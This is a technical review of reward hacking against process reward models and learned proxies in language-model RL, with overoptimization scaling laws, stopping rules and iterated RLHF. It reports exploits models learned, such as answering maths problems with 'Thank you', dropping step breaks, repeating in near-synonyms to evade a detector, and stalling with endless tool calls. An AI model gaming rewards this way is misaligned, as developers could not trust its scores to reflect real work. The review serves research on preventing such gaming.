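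The researchers observed three exploits. In one, which appeared when step scores were summed, the model planned solutions without carrying them out. Asked to evaluate a trigonometric expression, it described seven steps and calculated nothing. Another exploit was possible because responses were split into steps at double line breaks. One variant of training subtracted a baseline that penalized responses with more steps, so the model stopped producing double line breaks and its whole solution counted as one step.

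The last exploit eventually appeared in every run that used the PRM alone, even with the minimum. The model answered maths problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The PRM scores each step using only the response up to that step, so the score can't reflect that no solution follows, and "Thank you" contains no mathematical error. In the run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the process score rose at step 270 while the share of correct answers fell sharply.

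Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, found similar behaviour with two other PRMs. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems from AIME, a maths competition, using process scores alone. The scores rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%. One PRM estimates the chance of success, and the policy trained on its last score wrote elaborate but flawed reasoning. The other is designed to identify the first error, and the policy trained on its minimum score wrote almost nothing. AIME problems are very hard for such a small model, so accuracy had little room to fall and the experiment does not show that training made the model worse at maths.

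### Adding outcome rewards on a tenth of the problems

Cheng and colleagues also ran a version that used the correct answers to a random tenth of the problems, about 800. Responses to these problems earned an extra reward of 1 if the final answer was right. The table gives average accuracy over five benchmarks, in percent.

| Model | Before training | Process scores only | Outcome reward only | Process scores plus outcome reward on 10% |
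|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

(For Qwen2.5-Math-7B with process scores only, the paper prints an average of 49.3, but its five benchmark scores average 48.3. For Qwen2.5-7B, the five scores listed for process scores only also appear in another table under the combined reward, so one of the two labels is probably wrong.)

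The combined reward did best on all three models, but its 5-point lead on Qwen2.5-Math-7B is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because about 4.5 of those points come from AMC23, which has only 40 problems. Accuracy there rose from 60% to 82.5%, or nine more correct answers. The average on the other four benchmarks rose by only about 0.6 points. The lead over outcome rewards on Qwen2.5-7B was smaller, at 3.8 points, but was spread over four of the five benchmarks.

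The clearer benefit was stability. With the minimum and the 10% outcome reward, training was about as stable as with outcome rewards on every problem. The runs with process scores also reached the same accuracy in about 30% as many training steps. The scores in the table come from the best checkpoint saved during each run, which especially helps the process-only runs, since all of them ended in exploitation. Finding a checkpoint from before the exploitation began requires trusted evaluation, so even the process-only results depended on some outcome checks.

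A 10% share was not enough with the sum, where training collapsed at step 25 with or without the outcome rewards. That share also requires more checks than the 800 answers might suggest. Each training step used eight responses to each of 64 problems, so about 51 responses per step got an outcome check, or roughly 25,600 over 500 steps. A program could reuse each answer to check every new response to the same problem. If an expert has to judge each response separately, a 10% check rate takes far more work.

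The relative size of the two rewards may matter too. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the process rewards for Qwen2.5-7B, keeping the outcome rewards on 10% of problems, training collapsed at step 365. Until step 360, none of the highly repetitive responses had a correct final answer. Then some did, and they earned the full outcome reward as well, because the answer checker looked only at the final answer. Within five updates, accuracy had dropped sharply. The researchers tried withholding the reward from repetitive responses, but the model learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms that their detector missed.

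### A process reward on top of a full outcome reward

In a study of film-trailer editing, the process reward did harm even though every training run received an outcome score. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained Qwen3.5-9B on 716 tasks of four types: selecting shots, ordering them, trimming them, and finishing the edit with sound and transitions. The agent could look at footage and call editing tools for up to 100 turns. A program scored the first two task types against the released trailer. A language model judged part of the score for trimming and all of the score for the finishing task, called Fine Cut.

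A different language model rated each turn +1, 0 or −1. Training standardized each rating against those of other attempts at the same task and turn number, and added the result to the outcome credit with a weight of 0.5. This method doesn't add up the step scores, so the agent could not build up reward just by taking more turns. The table shows results on 81 new tasks, with four runs each.

| Training reward | Overall score | Fine Cut score | Turns per run | Runs cut off |
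|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.284 | 0.152 | 41.7 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 45.1 | 0.3% |
| Outcome and process, fixed weight | 0.334 | 0.239 | 82.4 | 44.1% |
| Outcome and process, faded out | 0.447 | 0.293 | 56.9 | 6.2% |

With the fixed weight, 143 of 324 runs were cut off because they reached a limit on turns, context or output before the agent finished, compared with one run for outcome rewards alone. Late in training, the agent kept calling tools to gather evidence and often never committed to a result. After update 30, the process reward kept rising while the outcome score fell. On shot selection, the agent's score fell from 0.657 before training to 0.482, about the same as it would have got by selecting every shot (0.478).

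The rating rules may explain this. New evidence relevant to the task earned +1, while a valid output file earned nothing by itself. In three of the four task types, the result was such a file, so looking at the footage again could earn a better rating than finishing. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that every added shaping term gives the policy something new to exploit, and here a trusted outcome score on every run did not prevent that exploitation.

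Zhao and colleagues then phased out the process reward. Its weight stayed at 0.5 until update 20, then fell as 0.5 × (1 − (u − 20)/10)³, where u is the update number. It reached zero at update 30 and stayed there until training ended at update 50. The cube makes the weight fall quickly, to 0.36 at update 21 and 0.06 at update 25. The agent gets early guidance but finishes training on the outcome alone, as it would with a shaping bonus that shrinks to zero.

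Fading gave the best overall score, mostly because it beat outcome-only training by 45% on Fine Cut. The two methods scored about the same on the other three task types. Fine Cut runs were long, averaging 87 turns before training, and the step judge rated 36% of those turns as bad and 17% as good. Outcome-only training gives every turn in a run the same credit, which may be why step ratings helped most on Fine Cut.

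The evidence for this schedule is still limited. Zhao and colleagues trained once with each reward and chose the fading window after seeing the fixed-weight run go wrong. The faded run also started from the fixed-weight run's checkpoint at update 20. On a new task, developers would need outcome scores during training to decide when to start fading.

### When a checked step is worth more than a checked outcome

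In these experiments, a model scored the steps. Developers can also apply trusted checks to steps, as Lightman and colleagues did, but they then have to decide how to divide their checking budget between steps and outcomes. Wang studied a task where step checks have a large advantage.

The agent sees a row of cues. There are also k hidden events, each of which depends on a different cue. Every cue and event is either +1 or −1. An event matches its cue with probability (1 + γ)/2, where γ is the strength of the dependence, so they match 80% of the time when γ = 0.6. The agent then chooses +1 or −1. In some worlds it succeeds if its choice equals the product of the hidden events, and in others if its choice equals the negative of that product. At the start, the agent doesn't know which cues matter or which kind of world it is in.

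A trusted check on a hidden event gives a label that correlates with the right cue at strength γ. A check on the outcome reveals only the product of all the events. This product is uncorrelated with any single cue, because the other events flip it half the time. It correlates only with the product of all k relevant cues, at strength γᵏ.

Detecting a correlation of size c takes on the order of 1/c² samples. Learning from outcome checks therefore takes on the order of γ^(−2k) episodes, and learning from step checks takes on the order of γ^(−2). For γ = 0.6 and k = 3, the outcome signal has strength 0.216, which gives 1/0.216², or about 21.4. The step signal has strength 0.6, which gives 1/0.6², or about 2.8. Learning from outcome checks takes about 7.7 times as many episodes, before counting the number of candidate cues. Wang proves that no method using outcome checks alone can avoid the γ^(−2k)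 growth.

In simulations with 32 cues and γ = 0.6, the median numbers of episodes needed to find the right rule were:

| Hidden events | Outcome checks | Step checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 477 | 478 |
| 2 | 1,819 | 478 |
| 3 | 5,552 | 598 |
| 4 | 21,176 | 598 |

For three events the ratio is 9.3, somewhat more than 7.7, because the outcome-only learner searches thousands of combinations of cues and the other learner searches only 32 single cues. Each episode in the last column includes a check on every hidden event. Wang priced a step check at a tenth of an outcome check, which makes the step route about 30 times cheaper for three events. The two routes would cost the same if a step check cost 3.1 times as much as an outcome check. The step route still needs one outcome check to find out whether success means matching the product or its opposite.

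This separation applies to finding the exact rule. With γ = 0.6 and three events, the best policy succeeds 60.8% of the time, 10.8 percentage points more often than random guessing. As the number of events k grows, this gap shrinks below any fixed tolerance, and a developer who can accept that loss needs no checks of either kind.

### Corridors and grids

Wang also tested whether neural networks benefit. In the corridor tasks, a network with memory sees the cues one at a time, waits through a delay, and then chooses. All learners used PPO, and γ was 0.8. One learner received outcome checks on 10% of episodes and step checks on 25%, and used the step labels as extra prediction targets for its memory. The main comparison learner used the same budget for outcome checks alone, which covered 15% of episodes when there were two events and 17.5% when there were three.

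With one event, both learned the task. With two, the outcome-only learner fell short of the best policy by 0.320, exactly the loss from guessing, while the learner with step checks typically reached the optimum. With three, the outcome-only learner fell short by 0.256, again the loss from guessing, and the learner with step checks by 0.066. The learner with step checks did better in all ten random worlds for each task. Training the outcome-only learner for four times as long didn't help.

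Another learner also did no better than guessing, even though it got an outcome check on every episode, four times as many labelled episodes as the step checks covered. The formula can't explain this, since at γ = 0.8 it gives outcome checks a disadvantage of only 1.6 for two events and 2.4 for three. A better explanation is that gradient training has trouble finding a product of cues when no single cue is informative on its own. Wang's follow-up without reinforcement learning supports this. For both two and three events, networks trained directly on step labels solved all ten worlds, while those trained on outcome labels at equal cost solved none.

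The results are less clear in the grid tasks, where the agent has to walk around a room to find the cues. In the two-event grid task, the learner with step checks solved five of ten worlds and the outcome-only learner solved two. In a version where the agent could also buy a check before choosing, they solved five and six, respectively. None of these differences was statistically significant. When Wang capped total training cost in that version, the learner with step checks solved two worlds and the outcome-only learner solved five, though the average difference was again within the uncertainty. Even a learner that had every outcome checked solved only two worlds in the two-event task, which suggests that finding the cues was the main difficulty.

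The advantage carried over to a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, that read the cues as lines in a sensor log. Step checks reduced its average shortfall by about 0.2, whether there were two events or three.

### When outcomes are enough

Jia and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, up to a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps. They assume that the outcome is a sum of step rewards, each determined by the state and action the learner observes. Suppose an agent goes through door A or B and then through door C or D. If A followed by C is worth 0.7 and B followed by C is worth 0.4, the learner can infer from these outcomes alone that A is worth 0.3 more than B.

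In their method, the learner fits step rewards whose sums match the recorded outcomes. Errors in different steps could cancel in one recorded run, but not in every run that combines the same states differently. The number of episodes needed grows at most with the cube of the number of steps, times a coverage factor. This factor measures how much more often the new policy visits any state and action than the policy that collected the data did.

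Wang's task violates the assumption about what the learner observes. The cues don't determine the hidden events, so a step check provides information that isn't in the record of the episode. Step rewards as Jia and colleagues define them would not help in this task, because every reward before the final choice would be zero.

The coverage condition also limits how useful Jia and colleagues' theorem is for language models. If each token is an action, the state is the whole text so far, so two responses never share a state again once they diverge. They note that the coverage factor then equals the coverage factor for entire responses, which can grow exponentially with length.

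Many real tasks probably fall between these two cases. Wang gives the example of a patch that is correct only if all its preconditions hold. Suppose it has three independent preconditions, each true half the time. The patch then works 25% of the time when a given precondition holds and never when that precondition fails, so outcome checks give some information about each one. Wang's exponential gap depends on outcomes that flip whenever any single event flips, so that the outcome alone gives no information about any one event.

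## How hard a proxy can be optimized for a given amount of trusted data

In standard RLHF, developers use all their trusted labels to train the reward model before the policy starts training, so the only choice left is how hard to optimize against it. If they stop too early, the policy misses improvements it could still have gained from the proxy, and if they continue too long, the true reward falls.

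### The overoptimization curve

Gao and colleagues measured this trade-off with their gold model. They write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and R for the gain in average gold reward over that policy. Two formulas fitted their results:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α controls the initial rise and β the later decline. (This β is not the weight of a KL penalty.) Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the gold reward well at n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is infinitely steep at d = 0, so it can't hold at the start of training.

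The gain from best-of-n peaks at d = α/2β, where it equals α²/4β. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals β times d. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, best-of-n peaks at d = 2, which is 4 nats or n = 147. The gain there is one standard deviation of the gold reward, and it falls to zero at 16 nats. Reinforcement learning declines more gently. Its gain reaches zero at 7.4 times the KL of its peak, compared with 4 times for best-of-n.

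These curves are averages over many prompts, and results on single prompts are much less regular. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With a very small proxy, best-of-10 selected "A sponge", and best-of-100 selected an answer about a tornado. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. At n = 30,000, the selected answer was about a pothole, and its gold score was higher than the sponge answer's.

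Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold reward declined later. The number of labels also mattered, but less regularly. Proxies of every size stayed close to chance, a loss of 0.693, until they had about 2,000 comparisons. Training on 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss only to 0.686, and four passes over the same 2,000 reduced it to 0.684. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655, so new labels helped more than repeated training on the same ones. Larger proxies needed about as many comparisons to beat chance as smaller ones did, although Gao and colleagues mention that some of their other internal results contradict this.

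A KL penalty did not improve the trade-off in these runs, because the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty made the policy settle at a smaller distance, as stopping an unpenalized run early would have done. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to training settings. If it holds, developers who use a penalty still need to know at what distance the gold reward peaks.

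The decline also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) and similar methods train the policy on preference pairs without fitting a reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested three such methods on summarization, with GPT-4 as the judge. Quality again rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted the results well, though a quadratic in d fitted about equally well. When the KL constraint was loose, most runs peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. The policies' accuracy on preference pairs had little relation to the quality of their summaries, so developers could not have found the peak from the training statistics.

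### Why noise alone does not explain the decline

Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus an independent error. Picking the highest score favours good responses, but it also favours responses whose error happens to be large and positive. If the true reward and the error are both normally distributed, a response that scores s points above average is truly better than average by

s × (variance of true reward) / (variance of true reward + variance of error).

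When the true reward and the proxy's error have equal variances, a response that scores 4 points above average on the proxy is on average only 2 points better in true reward. The proxy therefore exaggerates the gain, but the average true reward still rises with the proxy score.

A bounded error can't cause a lasting decline either. If the error never exceeds δ, the true reward of a response is at least its score minus δ, so if the score keeps rising, the true reward has to rise eventually too.

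Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to outputs unlike those the proxy trained on, such as answers far longer than any in its training data.

### A ceiling set by the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how the curve depends on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simple model. It contains a large stock of possible responses, and each has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response a suitable answer with probability p. Annotators compare M pairs of responses, which someone has picked without knowing the rewards or the prompt. The policy sees the results and the prompt, then chooses a suitable answer. It may move at most K nats, on average, from a starting policy that knows nothing about the rewards.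 Its expected gain is then at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The number p measures how well labels carry over from one prompt to another. It is the fraction of labelled responses that are possible answers to any given prompt, so if p is 0.01, only one in a hundred is.

The part of the bound that depends on K comes from the limit on how far the policy can move. The starting policy chooses without regard to reward, so its choice has the same average reward as a random response. A standard inequality then limits the gain from K nats of change to at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t. This limit is lowest at t = √(2K)/σ, where each term equals σ√(K/2) and their sum is σ√(2K).

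The part with M comes from counting the labelled responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and on average at most 2pM of those suit a given prompt. The labels contain no information about other responses, so choosing an unlabelled one gains nothing on average. Even a policy that knew the exact reward of every labelled response could only pick the best of about 2pM normal draws. The expected maximum of m such draws is at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean. The extra 1 in the formula covers the option of choosing an unlabelled response.

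Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to this ceiling. Annotators compare every pair among √(2M) responses, which reveals their full ranking. The policy then draws about e^K suitable responses at random and picks the highest-ranked one. For large K and M, its gain approaches σ√(2 min{K, log(p√M)}), and the ceiling is at most about √2 times this gain. The ceiling and the growth rate hold even when the labels are noisy.

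The table gives the ceiling for p = 0.01. The KL budget is K = log(1 + 2pM), where the two limits meet. A smaller budget leaves some of the labels' information unused, and a larger one cannot raise the ceiling.

| Comparisons | KL budget (nats) | Best-of-n with that KL | Ceiling on the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 56 | 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | 5.3 | 545 | 3.3σ |
| 100,000 | 7.6 | 5,440 | 3.9σ |
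| 1,000,000 | 9.9 | 54,400 | 4.5σ |

Using a thousand times as many labels raises the ceiling by a factor of only about 1.8. The n that the labels support grows almost in proportion to the number of labels.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on amounts of data ranging from 600 pairs to all 300,000. For each proxy, they found the n, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold reward on 128 new prompts.

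For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak reward, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. When the researchers added noise that changed a third of the labels, log M fitted slightly better than √(log M), with 95.4% against 95.1%. For the two larger proxies with clean labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better. The experiment gives strong evidence that returns to labels diminish roughly logarithmically, but weaker evidence for the square root, because √(log M) only rises from 2.5 to 3.6 over this range and is almost linear in log M.

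### Using the ceiling as a budget

The theorem doesn't establish that the KL budget in the table is a safe amount of optimization. The ceiling is flat beyond the budget, so the formula doesn't include any decline in true reward. Aouad and colleagues prove that a policy can approach the ceiling using a proxy equal to the average true reward of each response given all the labels. That proxy is right on average about whatever response the policy picks, so optimizing it harder never does harm. A trained network lacks this property, so true reward may start to fall well before the budget runs out.

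Small datasets are a particular problem. With 1,000 comparisons, Gao's proxies were barely better than guessing, so they could not get anywhere near 2.5σ. For p = 0.01, even the theoretical guarantee of coming close to the ceiling applies only with at least 80,000 comparisons.

The budget also depends heavily on p, which nobody has measured. With 1,000 comparisons, the budget is 0.2 nats if p is 0.0001, 3.0 if p is 0.01, and 7.6 if p is 1. The experiments don't help determine p, because Aouad and colleagues fitted the slope and intercept of each line freely.

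The assumption that rewards are independent is the hardest to defend. It means that knowing the reward of one response doesn't help predict the reward of any other, but people train reward models because they generalize. If the true reward depended on only a few features of a response, a few thousand comparisons might be enough to predict it for every response. The counting argument would then fail, and the real ceiling could be higher. Generalization can be treated as a larger p, but only roughly.

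The assumption that gold scores are normally distributed matters less, because the ceiling holds as long as the upper tail is thin enough. Aouad and colleagues plotted the gold scores for four prompts and found that all four distributions were skewed, with a longer lower tail than upper tail.

The law applies only when the pairs to be labelled are chosen in advance. If annotators compared only answers to the prompt that the policy will face, every label would be relevant, as if p were 1. Labelling the policy's own outputs during training, or choosing the most informative outputs to label, also breaks the assumption. Aouad and colleagues leave such adaptive labelling to future work, along with tests on human preferences and on policies that are actually trained.

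### When errors have heavy tails

The ceiling limits the true reward but not the proxy score. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average proxy score at a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, while its true reward stays about where it started. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential.

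Suppose the chance that an output's proxy score exceeds t is 1/t³. A score above 10,000 then has a one-in-a-trillion chance. If the policy raises that chance to one in 10,000 and otherwise behaves as before, its average proxy score rises by more than 1. The KL divergence from the original policy is only 0.0017 nats, and 99.99% of outputs are unaffected. Getting the same gain from scores above 100 takes 0.08 nats, so rarer and more extreme exploits need less KL. If the chance were e^(−t) instead, the gain would take about 1 nat at either threshold, and a KL penalty would have some effect.

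Kwa and colleagues prove only that such policies exist. Training may never find one, since a policy that learns from its own outputs is very unlikely to sample a one-in-a-trillion output. They also tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and most of the score distributions looked light-tailed. When they searched for token sequences with extreme scores, the best one was of little use as an exploit, because producing it in 1% of outputs would have used 13 nats and raised the average score by less than 0.03.

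Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, relaxing the KL penalty can increase the true reward without limit. But Gao and colleagues saw the true reward decline. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors depend on the true reward, though they don't rule out that Gao's proxies had heavy-tailed errors.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, worked out how best-of-n behaves under different kinds of error when the true reward is bounded. To illustrate their classification, suppose half of all responses are good (true reward 1) and half are bad (true reward 0). The table gives the probability that a response is good, given its proxy score.

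| Proxy score | Normal error | Laplace error | Heavy-tailed error | Normal error, twice as wide for bad responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% | 67% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% | 1.5% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% | under 0.1% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% | under 0.1% |

(All errors have a scale of 1 unless stated, and the heavy-tailed one is Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom.)

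To reach the same score, a good response needs an error one point smaller than a bad response needs. With normal errors, that one point matters more as scores rise, so very high scores almost always belong to good responses. With Laplace errors, the probability density falls by the same factor with every point, so the odds that a high-scoring response is good stay fixed as scores rise, and best-of-n levels off. With heavy-tailed errors, an error of 100 is almost as likely as one of 99, so the highest scores are almost no evidence of quality, and best-of-n ends up no better than a random pick.

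The last column shows how dependence can do even more damage than heavy tails. Only bad responses have errors wide enough to produce very high scores, so strong selection does much worse than picking at random. The errors are normal within each group, and a penalty on KL would not separate the groups. Kwa and colleagues give a related example in which only responses within one standard deviation of average have noisy scores. The very highest scores all come from these responses, so even unlimited selection ends with a gain of one standard deviation. (They give the limit as zero, but among the noisy responses the better ones still reach high scores more easily.)

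Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) have since looked for a penalty that works with heavy tails. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, they replace KL with the Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to outputs whose probability has grown many times over. In the example with scores above 10,000, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 9.2 nats, compared with 0.0017 for KL. They prove that a fixed Rényi budget limits how much the average proxy score can rise for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. The proof doesn't show that the true reward rises.

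They used a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and made the proxy's scores artificially heavy-tailed by raising them to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their signs. With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from its starting point. With higher-order Rényi penalties, the proxy's score and the stronger model's score agreed more closely. This transformation doesn't change the order of the proxy's scores, so it would not have affected best-of-n, which uses only the order.

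### Where to stop best-of-n

Best-of-n uses only the order of the proxy scores, so developers can use one set of outputs with both proxy and trusted scores to find the n at which true reward peaks. They convert each proxy score to a percentile u between 0 and 1. Let r(u) be the average true reward at that percentile. Best-of-n picks an output at percentile u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so its average true reward is the integral of r(u)·n·uⁿ⁻¹ from u = 0 to u = 1. Developers can calculate this for any n without generating more outputs.

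Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, turned this into a stopping rule called HedgeTune. It finds the n at which a further increase would bring no gain, by solving

∫ r(u)(1 + n log u)uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.

They also tune a softer version of best-of-n, which samples one of the n responses, giving higher-scoring responses a higher probability. A parameter λ sets how strongly it favours high scores. At λ = 0 the pick is uniform, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. The best λ makes percentile and true reward uncorrelated among the selected responses.

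Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and built a proxy that was right except at the top, where higher proxy scores meant lower true rewards. Even when this affected only the top 5% of responses, tuned soft selection got about 10% more reward than ordinary best-of-n from around n = 50. In another experiment, they trained small proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 labelled pairs, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs. Tuning found the peak when the gold reward rose and then fell, but the best setting was not to select at all when the proxy conflicted with the gold reward throughout.

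Gui and colleagues prove that the curve of average true reward over n can't have more turns than r(u), the average true reward at proxy percentile u. If r(u) rises and then falls once, stopping at the first decline is safe. Khalaf and colleagues state that the curve turns at most once for any bounded true reward, but this is too broad. Suppose responses are worth 0 in the bottom half of proxy scores, 1 from the 50th to the 90th percentile, 0.5 from there to the 99.9th, and 1 again in the top 0.1%. Best-of-4 then averages 0.77, best-of-50 only 0.53, and best-of-5,000 almost 1. A rule that stops at the first peak would stop at about n = 4 and miss the later rise.

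Gui and colleagues also tested how often real reward models need such a limit. They used public data with 32 responses per prompt and objective correctness scores for 13 reward models on five tasks. On half of the data, they checked whether the top eighth of responses by proxy score was less accurate than average. If it was, they capped n at the value that worked best on that half. They then measured the cap's effect on the other half.

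Only six of the 65 combinations had an inaccurate top eighth, and all six were on the same Python programming task. On those six, the cap improved accuracy by 9.2 percentage points over best-of-32. Even with the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model, best-of-32 was 7.6 points less accurate than a single random response. These results cover only n up to 32, and exploits too rare to appear among 32 responses may still matter at larger n.

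Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, try to avoid trusted labels altogether. Their method estimates the shape of the upper tail of proxy scores for each prompt, then selects hard when very few responses score near the top and more cautiously when many do. They report better results than fixed selection rules on maths, multiple-choice and preference tasks. But the shape of the scores doesn't show whether the highest-scoring responses are good. Gui and colleagues used a simple measure of the spread of top scores to predict where a cap would help, and it did worse than guessing. The accuracy of the top eighth and the proxy's overall accuracy at ranking responses were both excellent predictors, but measuring either requires trusted labels.

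Those labels have to cover the part of the distribution that best-of-n selects from. At n = 64, nearly half of the selected responses come from the top 1% of proxy scores, but a thousand trusted checks on random outputs would include only about ten from that range. If the proxy is wrong only about the top 0.1%, the error changes the result of best-of-10 by at most 1% of the full reward range, but best-of-1,000 picks from that region 63% of the time. Developers who have tested a proxy at small n therefore can't assume that the curve keeps rising at larger n.

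## Retraining the proxy as the policy learns to exploit it

Developers do not have to spend all their trusted labels before the policy starts training. They can hold some back and use them on what the policy produces later. Practitioners call this iterated or online RLHF, and each round has the same four steps:

1. Train the policy against the current proxy.
2. Stop and sample new outputs from the trained policy.
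3. Collect trusted judgements of those outputs.
4. Retrain the proxy with the new judgements, then return to step 1.

A round can be any size. In the formal version in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each round adds a single comparison to a growing dataset. Experimenters have used rounds of 64 to more than 25,000 comparisons.

Checking the new outputs helps because training makes exploits common. In the toy case, 1% of the starting policy's outputs are exploits, so 100 trusted checks find one on average and have a 37% chance of finding none. After optimization as strong as best-of-100, 63% of outputs are exploits. Ten checks then find about six, and retraining can teach the proxy to score them at 0.2.

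### Labels go out of date

Even with enough labels on the starting policy's outputs to include rare exploits, the proxy could still become inaccurate as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows that the best proxy for the old outputs is generally not the best one for the new outputs, even with unlimited labels. A network that can't match people's judgements everywhere learns to match them where it has the most data.

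Suppose an answer of x hundred words has a true reward of 2x − x², which is highest at 100 words, and the proxy can only be a straight line. The starting policy writes answers of 0 to 100 words, all lengths being equally likely. The best-fitting line has a slope of +1, so the policy learns to write more, and further labels from the starting policy would not change the slope. Once the policy writes 100 to 200 words, the best line for the new answers has a slope of −1. If the developers keep only the new labels, the policy returns to short answers and the next proxy again rewards longer answers more. If they pool both sets, the slope is 0 and the policy stops swinging between short and long answers.

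Human labels can go out of date within weeks. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed 15 successive versions of a model that plays characters in its chat apps. Annotators talked to the characters and compared pairs of responses, and the developers retrained a 70-billion-parameter reward model as each batch of comparisons arrived. The table compares the accuracy of the September reward model, trained on only the first batch, with that of the December model, trained on all four. Guessing would score 50%.

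| Batch of comparisons | September 2024 reward model | December 2024 reward model |
|---|---|---|
| September | 60.8% | 64.4% |
| October | 50.3% | 63.1% |
| November | 50.0% | 64.8% |
| December | 51.3% | 66.9% |

The September model did no better than chance on the next batch. On a second kind of data, where annotators judged responses in recorded conversations, its accuracy fell from 72.5% to between 56% and 58%. The product was also changing, so the shift in the policy may not explain the whole drop.

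Because new labels are expensive, *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also tests reweighting the old ones. It weights each old comparison by how much more likely the current policy is than the starting policy to produce those two responses. In the toy case, a labelled exploit would count about 63 times as much as before, but if the old data contains no exploit, there is nothing to weight. On a summarization task, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way over three stages beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for ordinary training on the same labels.

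The weighting probably accounts for little of the improvement. To reduce noise, the researchers raised the weights to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into about 1.01. They also reset the KL penalty's reference point at each stage. In a separate single-run test, that reset alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%.

### Four rounds against a gold model

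In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the retraining loop for four rounds. Each round added comparisons of the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions, labelled by a 7-billion-parameter gold model. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the proxies had 70 million. They ran most settings eight times.

The first experiment compared three ways of using the accumulated labels, with the policy restarted from its original state in every round. One proxy was trained on all the labels, another on only the latest 1,000, and a third on 1,000 sampled from all rounds. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its original state. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at that distance with all three methods.

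Pooling all the labels worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. By the last round, the pooled proxy had trained on four times as many comparisons as either of the others, which may fully explain its advantage. Pooling needs no extra labels, though, because all three methods collect the same number and the other two leave most of them unused. The latest-only proxy is better evidence that new outputs matter, because in round four it trained on no more labels than the first-round proxy, but on later outputs, and performed much better.

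Merging the proxies from different rounds was less useful than pooling the data. With the small proxies, averaging their scores or their weights did about as well as using the newest proxy alone. With 160-million-parameter proxies, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score did, by round four, almost as well as pooling the data.

The starting point for the policy in each round had a larger effect. Restarting from the original policy was the most reliable. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's policy, it overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. Long training had reduced the variety of its outputs, so later rounds had few distinct outputs to learn from. Starting from a blend of the old and new weights led to improvement from round to round, but the worst runs did not recover.

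Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained in the fourth with every design. The single-round formula for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β log d), would suggest much larger gains if each round continued from the last policy and α and β stayed the same. Covering the distance d in k equal rounds would then raise the gain by βd log k. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, four rounds would raise the gain from 5 to 12 at the distance where the gain from a single round peaks. In these experiments, however, continuing from the last policy was the worst choice.

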